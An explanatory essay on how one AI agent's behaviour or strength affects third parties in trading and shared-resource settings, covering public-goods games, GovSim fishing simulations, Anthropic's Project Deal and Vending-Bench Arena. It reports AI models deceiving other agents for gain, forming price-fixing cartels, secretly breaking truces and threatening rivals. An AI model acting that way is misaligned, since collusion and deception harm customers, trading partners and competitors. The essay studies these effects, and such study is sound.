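Defenders of informed trading reply that it makes prices more accurate, and the evidence from language models partly supports them. In the simulations of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices came steadily closer to a share's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, and this held for all three models tested. In Galanis's markets, more capable groups less often produced a market that was almost certain of the wrong answer, but a typical market was not significantly more accurate.

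One better-informed agent may make prices more accurate, but many traders using the same model can make them less accurate. These traders may share errors, which then add up instead of canceling out (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026).

Accurate prices mostly benefit people other than the traders who lose money to the better-informed one. Galanis cites earlier research on how managers, lenders, investors and regulators learn from share prices and use them in decisions. For example, managers who see their company's share price fall after announcing a takeover may reconsider it, which could benefit employees and long-term shareholders who never trade. Uninformed traders who arrive later also benefit from narrower spreads. Uninformed traders who trade while the information is still private bear the cost, and their losses may be larger or smaller than the benefit to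 everyone else.

The reply is weakest for races to trade first on public news. The price would reflect the news almost immediately whoever won, and no manager or lender makes a better decision because a price changed a few millionths of a second sooner.

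## Shared resources: one cooperative or selfish agent in a group

When a trader gains from better information, other traders usually lose money. In a group that shares a resource, one agent's behavior can also change the total amount available.

Economists study shared resources with the public-goods game. Five agents hold 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all five, including those who gave nothing. If nobody gives, each agent ends with 10 tokens. If a developer steers one agent to give everything and the others still give nothing, each agent receives 4 tokens from the pot. The steered agent ends with 4 tokens and the other four end with 14 each.

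A token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent keeps all its tokens. If all five agents gave everything, each would end with 20. Making one of them selfish leaves it with 26 and the others with 16. An agent that gives everything lowers its own total by 6 and raises each other agent's total by 4, however much the others give.

This changes if the pot produces nothing until at least two agents give. If nobody else gives, steering one agent to give everything helps nobody, because its contribution is lost. If one other agent was already giving all its tokens, the same change benefits the others twice as much as in the original game, because both agents' contributions now produce something.

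| Others already giving everything | Effect on the changed agent | Effect on each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0 |
| One | −2 | +8 |
| Two or more | −6 | +4 |

A minimum can also give the other agents a reason to contribute. Suppose the pot triples instead of doubling. Once one agent is sure to give, a second agent that joins it ends with 12 instead of 10, so giving becomes its best response. The three agents that stay out end with 22 each, so each of the four other agents would prefer that one of the others give.

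### Free-riding, copying and restraint

Suppose all five agents start by giving half their tokens in the original game, so that each ends with 15. A developer then steers one to give all 10. The outcome depends on what the other four do:

| Response of the other four | Changed agent ends with | Each other agent ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Keep giving 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Free-ride by giving nothing | 4 | 14 |
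| Copy the changed agent | 20 | 20 |

If all four free-ride, they end up worse off than before the change, even though each does better by keeping its own tokens.

The changed agent could also punish the others. Keeping a token earns an agent 0.6 more than giving it, so a fine of more than 0.6 for each token kept would make giving tokens the best response. If the threat works, everyone ends with 20. If the others keep their tokens anyway, they pay the fines and gain nothing.

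### Guilt and envy in learning agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs act in the same environment, and each learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. If a developer changes one program's reward, the others keep learning and adapt to the change. The results therefore include both the direct effect on third parties and the effect of these adaptations.

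*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of this kind. Groups of five agents played two simple video games in which they collected apples worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from its water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. Variants of both games later became part of Melting Pot, a test suite discussed below.

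Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games, so the researchers changed some agents' rewards to penalize unequal payoffs. An agent with "guilt" loses reward when it earns more than the others, and one with "envy" loses reward when it earns less.

In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two of them regularly cleared waste and the group's total return was high. Guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that other agents can exploit those with guilt. Envy didn't help, because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive to that agent.

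In Harvest, guilt in all five agents helped only a little, while envy in just one of the five was enough to keep the apples growing. The envious agent fined those that picked too much. Fines work better in Harvest than in Cleanup because the other agents only need to pick less, whereas in Cleanup they have to learn a new task.

It is harder to say whether the unaltered agents benefited. The successful Cleanup groups had no unaltered agents, and Harvest had four, but the published results are for the whole group. Those results show that fines took up a large part of the group's gains. A fined agent comes out ahead only if better-kept apple patches bring it more than 50 extra apples per fine.

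McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, varied the preferences of whole populations by giving each agent a target for how rewards should be split between itself and the others, ranging from fully selfish to fully altruistic. Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 30, played Cleanup or a version of Harvest.

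Populations of pure altruists earned high totals, but a few agents collected most of the apples while the rest served them. In Cleanup, mixed populations that leaned strongly toward altruism earned over three times as much as pure altruists (1,939 points against 564) and shared the points far more equally. In Harvest, pure altruists earned more in total than the mixed populations (1,553 points against 1,168) but shared the points less equally.

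The study found that, within a mixed population, more altruistic agents cleared more waste and more often left the last apple in a patch. The more altruistic an agent was, the more its companions earned relative to it. This fits free-riding on generous agents, although a relative measure can't show whether the companions earned more in absolute terms. The study also did not change one agent while holding the others fixed.

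### A selfish newcomer at the lake

Language models have since played similar games in words. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons every month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

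Overfishing has the same effects as selfishness in the token game. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10. The remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80, so everyone must cut their catch to 6 tons the next month to let the lake refill. Over the two months, the overfisher catches 26 tons and each of the others catches 16. If everyone had taken 10 tons each month, each would have caught 20.

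Piatti and colleagues let four agents manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. All five used GPT-4o, the best model they had tested. The resource lasted the full year in 33% of runs, down from 53% without the newcomer, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 35. Even if the newcomer had caught nothing, the original four would have averaged 43.5 tons each, so they lost at least a third of their catch.

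Selfishness may not explain all of this loss. The newcomer had not seen the group's earlier agreements, and an ordinary newcomer might have overfished for the same reason. The drop in survival also amounts to only three runs out of 15. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of persuasion by having different models share the lake. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, empties the lake in the first month when it plays only with copies of itself.

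| Group of five | Months the lake lasted | Average catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Five DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 |
| Four DeepSeek-V3, one GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 96 |
| Three DeepSeek-V3, two GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43 |
| One DeepSeek-V3, four GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 24 |
| Five GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 |
| Five GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120 |
| Four GPT-4-turbo, one GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 32 |

One careless agent among four careful ones usually overfished in the first month, heard a proposal of 10 tons each, and agreed to it. With DeepSeek-V3, the agreement saved the lake. Catches were nearly equal, so each agent lost between 20 and 26 tons over the year, compared with the 4 tons it would have lost if the group had let the lake refill in the second month.

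With GPT-4-turbo, the lake collapsed even though the small model cut back. Once the stock is down to 80 tons, a promise to catch only 10 tons each comes too late. Even if all five keep it, the stock falls to 60 tons, then 20, and the lake is empty in the fourth month. For the stock to recover, the others have to fish below the usual limit for a while.

One careful agent among four careless ones made almost no difference, because the careless agents emptied the lake before the careful one had much chance to persuade them. Similarly, a lone contributor achieves nothing when the pot needs two contributors.

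In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one of four GovSim agents uncooperative in six ways, such as greed, threats or deception. Averaged over all six, the mean catch per agent fell from 120 to 55 with GPT-5-mini and from 58 to 33 with the largest Llama model they tested. With Mistral-7B it stayed at 20, because the resource ran out in the first month with or without the uncooperative agent. An uncooperative agent does the most harm in the groups that cooperate best, so a test among weak models could make it look harmless.

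### How messages help a free-rider

Communication restrained the careless agents at the lake, but it can also help a dishonest one. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies a four-agent game similar to Cleanup, in which each agent either harvests apples or cleans. Each agent used Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, and received one of three private instructions. "Neutral" agents were told to maximize their own payoff, "benevolent" agents not to take advantage of others, and "deceptive" agents to mislead others for their own benefit.

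Comparing groups that differ in only one agent gives the third-party effect directly:

| Change to one agent | Messages allowed | Effect on it, per round | Effect on each of the other three | Effect on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to deceptive, among three benevolent agents | Yes | +5.63 | −1.01 | +2.60 |
| Neutral to deceptive, among three benevolent agents | No | −0.27 | +0.42 | +0.99 |
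| Benevolent to deceptive, among three neutral agents | Yes | +5.70 | −0.86 | +3.12 |
| Benevolent to deceptive, among three neutral agents | No | +1.89 | −0.42 | +0.63 |

When the four agents can exchange messages, the deceptive one gains a great deal and the other three lose, but the group's total rises. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that honest agents who could talk cleaned too much and left apples on the trees. The deceptive agent harvested more, so part of its gain took nothing from the others. A developer who looked only at the total would count the change as an improvement and miss the other three agents' losses.

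Deception lowered an agent's earnings when the same model played a repeated game with a single partner. A deceptive agent earned 1.69 per round against a neutral partner, while two neutral agents earned 2.33 each. A partner can respond to deception by refusing to cooperate, which hurts only the two of them. Agents who stop cleaning a shared orchard, by contrast, also hurt one another.

### Copying in groups of up to 256

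Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups by having models write strategies as short programs. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for "collective" strategies, which put the group first, and "selfish" ones, which put the agent first. They mixed each model's two kinds of strategy in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The agents could not communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

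The total payoff generally fell as the selfish share grew, but how fast depended on the game, the model and the size of the group:

- **Public goods.** Groups of Claude or GPT strategies did much worse once the collective share dropped to around 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies cooperated much more often than the other models' did.
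- **A threshold game.** Everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. Totals peaked when about half the strategies were collective, because any further contributor pays a cost and helps nobody.
- **A shared stock that regrows.** Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix. With 64 agents, even an entirely collective group reached only 50% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. All-collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size.

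These totals don't show the effect of one agent, but the strategies help explain it. In the public-goods game with four agents, each earns 2 per round if all cooperate. If one always defects and the others keep cooperating as long as at least one other player cooperated in the previous round, the defector earns 2.5 per round and the others earn 1.5 each. If the others cooperate only when every other player did, everyone defects from the second round on and earns 1 per round. The collective strategies from Claude and GPT were closer to the tolerant rule, and Gemini's were closer to the strict one.

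Under the strict rule, agents copy selfishness, and the selfish agent hurts itself as well as the others. How the others respond matters even more in large groups, because with 256 agents, one agent's choice changes each of the others' payoffs by less than 0.01 per round unless they respond to it.

Users may also copy one another's choice of agent. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to switch to the model and attitude chosen by a user with a higher payoff.

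| Game | Collective share at the end, groups of 4 | Collective share at the end, groups of 64 | Welfare score, groups of 4 | Welfare score, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

A selfish agent usually earns more than the cooperators in its own group, so selfishness spreads when agents imitate higher earners. With groups of four, some groups contain only cooperators by chance and earn enough for others to copy them. With groups of 64, all-cooperator groups almost never form.

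Evidence about how people copy each other may not carry over to language models. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a network game that hundreds of people had played. Cooperation in the best-matching model fell and then leveled off, as it had among people. But the agents varied less than people did and responded differently to what their neighbors had done. A realistic average level of cooperation is therefore not enough to predict how the group would react if somebody changed one member.

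Evidence that punishment restrains language models is weaker still. *Harvest* agents learned from fines over many games, while a language model with fixed weights has only the record of the current game to learn from. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents played a public-goods game and could pay to punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Punishment raises cooperation among people, but it did not raise cooperation among these agents at any model size tested. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters tended to punish the more generous agents more. These models are small, and larger ones may respond differently.

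### The agent that moves last

An agent's position in the group can matter as much as how cooperative or selfish it is. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model share a pool of $120. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to the original $120. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of whatever remains. In the basic version, all four choose at the same time and each can take at most $30. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left.

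| Average payoff per agent over the game, leader included | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 263 | 271 | 238 |
| GPT-5 | 231 | 235 | 46 |
| o3 | 232 | 176 | 138 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 230 | 128 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 258 | 49 | 11 |

Borah also reports how equally the four agents shared these payoffs. If the three ordinary agents earned about the same, GPT-5's boss made roughly 294, more than the 231 each agent made in the game of equals, while the others made slightly less, at 216 each. With a king, the ordinary agents made only about 43 each and the king about 55. Lifting the limit on what the leader could take hurt the leader too, because the pool ran out after about four rounds.

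GPT-5's ordinary agents also took more under a king, exceeding their share of the sustainable amount in 64% of their turns, compared with 8% under a boss. In their written reasoning, they often treated restraint as futile because the king could take whatever they left. This is the response part of the effect, and it made the collapse come sooner.

The titles "king" and "peasant" seem to matter little. When Borah replaced them with neutral labels, GPT-4o still kept the pool going in all five runs and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it almost at once. GPT-4o-mini could work out a sustainable amount, though, since it answered every such question correctly in a separate test.

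Among equals, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini earned nearly the same, 263 and 258 per agent. With a king, an agent who chose last and without a limit, they earned 238 and 11. A developer who compared the two models only among equals would have no warning of what could happen to the other agents under a king.

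## Project Deal: stronger and weaker models trading for people

In December 2025, language models haggled over real belongings for 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports what happened when some employees had a weaker model than others and didn't know it.

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and each participant later received a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody could step in or veto a deal.

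Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a fifty-fifty chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one market counted, an all-Opus one, and participants learned which it was after filling in a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

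### What chance assignment adds

Project Deal randomly chose who got Haiku. In an ordinary market, people who pay for the best agent may also own more valuable things or know more about prices, so their better results might have little to do with the model. Non-randomized line-ups, like those in Vending-Bench Arena, leave similar doubts. In Project Deal, the same people also took the same goods and instructions into all four markets, so the researchers could compare many participants' own results across markets.

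These are the estimated differences between having Opus and having Haiku. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models actually did equally well. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the estimates and p-values.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Approximate range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person in each market | +2.07 | +0.8 to +3.3 | 0.001 |
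| Chance that a listed item sells, in percentage points | +6.6 | −0.2 to +13.5 | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 | 0.015 |

The advantage in the number of deals is well established. The difference in the chance of a sale is not statistically significant, and the price differences could be from a few tens of cents to about five dollars.

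Project Deal randomized which model each person had, but not which deals took place. As Anthropic points out, the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The count of deals doesn't have this problem.

Random assignment also can't show how strangers or companies would fare. The participants were volunteers from one office, spending money from their employer, and some cared more about goodwill than price. One asked his agent to be nice because the others were his coworkers. Agents trading for businesses with something to lose might exploit a weaker opponent more, or the businesses might watch them more closely.

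### What the trading partner pays

In two of the markets, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer. The price was $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, so the buyer paid the seller $27 more when the seller had the stronger model.

Competition among buyers helped the seller in another case. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested agents bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and agreed to $35 after a buyer haggled.

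On average, switching a seller from Haiku to Opus costs the buyer $2.68, and switching the buyer instead costs the seller $2.45, if the two would have made a deal anyway. The median price was $12, so these amounts are about a fifth of a typical sale. If both sides switch, the effects nearly cancel and the price rises by $0.23.

The average prices for each pairing in the mixed markets give a different picture:

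| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Deals | Average price | Same-item estimate, compared with two Opus agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 | – |
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 | +$2.45 |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 | −$2.68 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 | −$0.23 |

Opus sellers averaged $5.55 more from Haiku buyers than from Opus buyers, over twice the same-item estimate. Part of the gap may exist because different pairs traded different goods. Opus may also have done especially well against Haiku, which the same-item estimates would not capture because they measure the effects of the seller's and buyer's models separately. However, the averages alone are a poor guide, because Haiku sellers averaged slightly more from Opus buyers than Opus sellers did, even though Haiku sellers got less for the same item.

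Haiku users bought 145 items and sold 156 in the two mixed markets. If about half the agents used Haiku, the same-item estimates imply that worse prices transferred about $11 per market from each Haiku user to the people they traded with.

A hard bargainer can also leave its partner without a deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured how pairs of models split the *surplus*, the gap between what an item is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller. As a seller, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little and took 72.6% of the surplus, but it had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 91.7%. OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, but it then made concessions and combined a large share of the surplus with a high deal rate. These results suggest that buyers lose to o3 mainly on price,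 while buyers facing Gemini 2.5 Pro more often get no deal, which leaves both sides with nothing.

### Losing without noticing

Haiku's users got worse deals, but their survey answers barely reflected it. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 for fairness and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Opus's users rated their satisfaction 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant.

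Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred the purchases and sales Opus had made for them, and 11 preferred Haiku's. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred the same model, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

The survey also showed these participants the results of all four markets, so someone who had sold a bike for $38 in one and $65 in another could see both prices. A customer in a real market would see only the $38 and might be happy with it. A developer therefore can't count on complaints to reveal that a stronger agent is taking money from its users' trading partners.

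### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked for friendly agents, while one wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". To compare these approaches, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' items went for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, the effect was about $1 and not significant (p = 0.275). Aggressive instructions also didn't significantly change the chance of a sale. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which could easily be chance (p = 0.778).

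If an instruction changes neither the price nor the chance of a deal, it doesn't affect anyone's outcome, even if it makes the agent sound as different as the one that bargained throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. But the experiment couldn't rule out a useful effect, because the approximate range for aggressive buyers runs from paying $3.30 less to paying $4.50 more, which includes the $2.45 that Opus saved its buyers. The comparison is also weaker than the one between models, since participants chose their own instructions and kept them in all four markets, and people who ask for hard bargaining may differ from those who don't.

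Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested instructions more directly. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. The researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's results again depended more on its model than on its instructions.

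Those results concern Claude models trading goods. Instructions can matter more elsewhere, as the selfish prompt did for Llama in the Dictator Game.

Project Swap also found a limit on what better bargaining can achieve. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. According to Anthropic, the markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users, not because they traded badly. A longer interview might help a participant more than a tougher agent would. It could also hurt someone else, because only one person can take home each book.

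### The rival who misses a deal

A bystander's loss may not show up anywhere, unlike a trading partner's, which shows up in the price. Suppose two people want the same snowboard, and one values it at $80 and could have bought it for $50. If the other switches to a stronger agent that closes the deal first, the person who misses out is $30 worse off, but the sales record shows only that someone bought a snowboard.

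Higher prices can also hurt other sellers by leaving the buyer with less to spend. Paying $65 for the bike instead of $38 leaves the buyer with $35 of a $100 budget instead of $62.

Opus users made about two more deals than Haiku users, but that difference doesn't show how many deals Haiku users lost to them. Suppose everyone makes six deals when all have Opus. If Haiku users make four in a mixed group and Opus users still make six, the difference is two, but Opus users have taken no deals from Haiku users. The difference is also two if Haiku users make five and Opus users make seven, but then each Opus user has gained a deal that a Haiku user lost.

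The deal totals suggest that Opus users take nothing from Haiku users. The two all-Opus markets produced 418 deals, or about 6.1 per person in each market, counting each deal once for the buyer and once for the seller. The mixed markets produced 364. If half the agents in the mixed markets used Haiku, Opus users made about 6.2 deals each, roughly as many as in an all-Opus market, and Haiku users made about 4.4.

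Most of the missing deals were between two Haiku agents. If the models had traded equally well, each of the four pairings of seller and buyer would have made about 104 deals, a quarter of the all-Opus total. Haiku agents made only 52 with each other, while the other three pairings each made between 93 and 115. Two weak agents may have failed to reach agreements that stronger ones would have found.

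This evidence is suggestive at best. The two all-Opus markets produced 186 and 232 deals with the same models. That difference of 46 is larger than the difference of 27 between the averages for all-Opus and mixed markets. The total for Opus users could also have stayed steady because they lost some deals to having weaker partners and gained others from having weaker rivals.

A sharper test would compare the same person's purchases, sales and prices across markets. Everyone who had Opus in a mixed market also had it in both all-Opus markets, with the same goods and instructions, so the comparison would show how they fared when about half the market's agents were downgraded. It wouldn't isolate the effect of replacing one agent among 69, which would be much harder to detect without an experiment designed to measure displacement.

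### When the fastest seller wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where businesses compete more directly for each sale. Customers' agents search for a business, ask it questions and pay for an order. Businesses' agents answer the questions and propose orders. The customers are invented, and so are the businesses, which include Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

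Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested strongly favored the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A business with better food could therefore lose customers to a rival whose agent had become faster.

Suppose two restaurants each charge $10 for a meal that costs them $6 to make. A customer values the first restaurant's meal at $15 and the second's at $12, and accepts whichever offer comes first. If a developer speeds up the second restaurant's agent so that it answers first:

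- The second restaurant gains $4.
- The first restaurant, a bystander, loses $4.
- The customer, the changed agent's partner, loses $3.

When a stronger agent only changes the price of a deal that would have happened anyway, one side gains what the other loses. Here the three together lose $3, because the customer ends up with a worse meal. The second restaurant's developer would see only higher sales.

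Frontier models came close to the best possible total benefit when search worked ideally, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. A test with only a few businesses could therefore miss much of the harm.

Project Deal could not have revealed an advantage from speed alone, because its Slack channel randomly picked which agent acted next.

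## Vending-Bench Arena: different models in the same simulated market

In Project Deal, people were randomly assigned a stronger or weaker model, and each agent traded a few belongings. In Vending-Bench Arena, a handful of chosen models each run an entire business and compete for a simulated year.

Vending-Bench Arena grew out of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which tests one model at a time. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds wholesalers on the internet, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. According to the prompt, only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts.

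In the Arena, each model runs its own machine at the same location. The models can email one another, trade goods and agree on prices, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Nobody polices these agreements. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every email to management in the July round got the same automatic reply, and no action followed.

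### The 2026 rounds

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. Andon Labs described three of the later rounds in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The July balances below are rounded figures from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Opus and Fable are versions of Claude, and Kimi K3 is a Chinese model.

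| Round | Models and average final balances | Games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and one other | – | Opus 4.6 recruited all its rivals |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both beat Opus 4.8 | – | Opus 4.8 joined some |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both beat Fable 5 | 5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol $7,400, Opus 5 $7,000, Kimi K3 $3,200 | 6 | All three models made and broke them |
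| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | 4 | None |

Press reports often confuse Arena balances with the scores of models that ran a machine alone. In the Arena, Opus 5 earned about $7,000 and lost to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) give its result against competitors in July as $11,182, which was its solo average. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won, but Vending Times reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance.

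| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $7,400 |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All five models earned less with rivals in the market. Opus 5's earnings fell the most, by about $4,200, and Opus 5.5's fell the least, by about $1,100. These drops come from adding two competitors at once, so they don't measure the effect of changing one competitor's disposition.

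### Who gains when some sellers agree on a price

In the earlier price market, a cartel helped both its members and the outsider, because the products differed slightly and most customers stayed with the members. In the Arena, customers almost always pick the cheapest option, as Andon Labs notes, so cartel members can lose nearly all their sales to a seller left out of the agreement.

Suppose three machines sell the same soda, which they buy for $1 a can. Each day, 30 customers each buy one can from the cheapest machine, splitting evenly if prices are equal. All three machines charge $1.50 at first. An agreement then raises the price to $2. This 33% increase is close to the 34% by which Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks after accepting one rival's proposal.

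| Prices | A earns per day | B earns per day | C earns per day | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $1.50 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $45 |
| A and B agree on $2, C stays at $1.50 | $0 | $0 | $15 | $45 |
| A and B agree on $2, C charges $1.95 | $0 | $0 | $28.50 | $58.50 |
| All three agree on $2 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $60 |
| A then breaks the agreement and charges $1.95 | $28.50 | $0 | $0 | $58.50 |

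C, which never joined the cartel, can triple its profit without doing anything. If it raises its price to just under the cartel's, it earns almost six times as much as before, and customers pay nearly the full cartel price.

The June results fit this pattern. Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price agreements, GPT-5.5 stayed out of them, and Fable 5 finished last. In one game, Fable 5 considered fixing prices with a rival, Owen, because "penny wars" were squeezing them both, which suggests someone else was undercutting them. But the finishing order can't show that the agreements caused Fable 5's losses or that GPT-5.5 profited from them. Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran a machine alone, so it may have just been worse at the business. Daily prices and sales before and after each agreement would help settle this.

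It is also unclear how stable these dispositions are. GPT-5.5 had taken part in price cartels in an earlier round, so its refusals in June may have depended on who was asking or what they offered. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. After adjusting for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

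### Broken truces

When all the sellers make an agreement, each has a reason to break it, as the last row of the example shows. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times. Over the six games, Opus 5 broke eleven truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one.

TechFeed describes a case in which Opus 5 dropped its agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week. Meanwhile, both of Kimi K3's rivals charged low prices. If Kimi K3 kept to the agreed price that week, it must have lost sales, probably to both rivals, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which hadn't broken that agreement. In the example, a week of secret undercutting by A would earn A an extra $129.50 and cost B and C $70 each.

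Kimi K3 finished the year about $3,800 behind Opus 5 on average. Broken truces probably don't explain most of that gap, since the three models together broke only 14 truces in six games, and a weaker model would have fallen behind anyway.

Breaking truces didn't win the round for Opus 5 either. It finished about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke far fewer. We can't rule out from the balances that Opus 5 would have earned less if it had kept its truces.

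Opus 4.8 tried to keep agreements in place with threats. It warned one rival that it and another seller had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast the rival in a price war. If such a threat works, the other members of the agreement benefit as much as the model that makes it, and customers keep paying the higher price.

### A seller that charges too much

In May, Opus 4.8 priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, writing about "premium positioning". Customers who almost always buy the cheapest option would have gone to GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, both of which beat it. I infer this from how the customers behave, but the inference needs fewer assumptions than the claims about cartels. Opus 4.8 could lose nearly every Coke sale, whereas the seller whose price a developer held at 37 still kept many of its customers.

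Nobody had told Opus 4.8 to be restrained, but its rivals would have gained just as much if it had raised its prices out of generosity. It also made the mistake of often leaving its machine mostly empty, which sends customers to its rivals too. Another mistake was paying suppliers about twice the prices Opus 4.7 negotiated, which benefited the suppliers. Rivals gain from this only if it leads Opus 4.8 to charge more or leaves it short of money for stock.

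### Suppliers and customers

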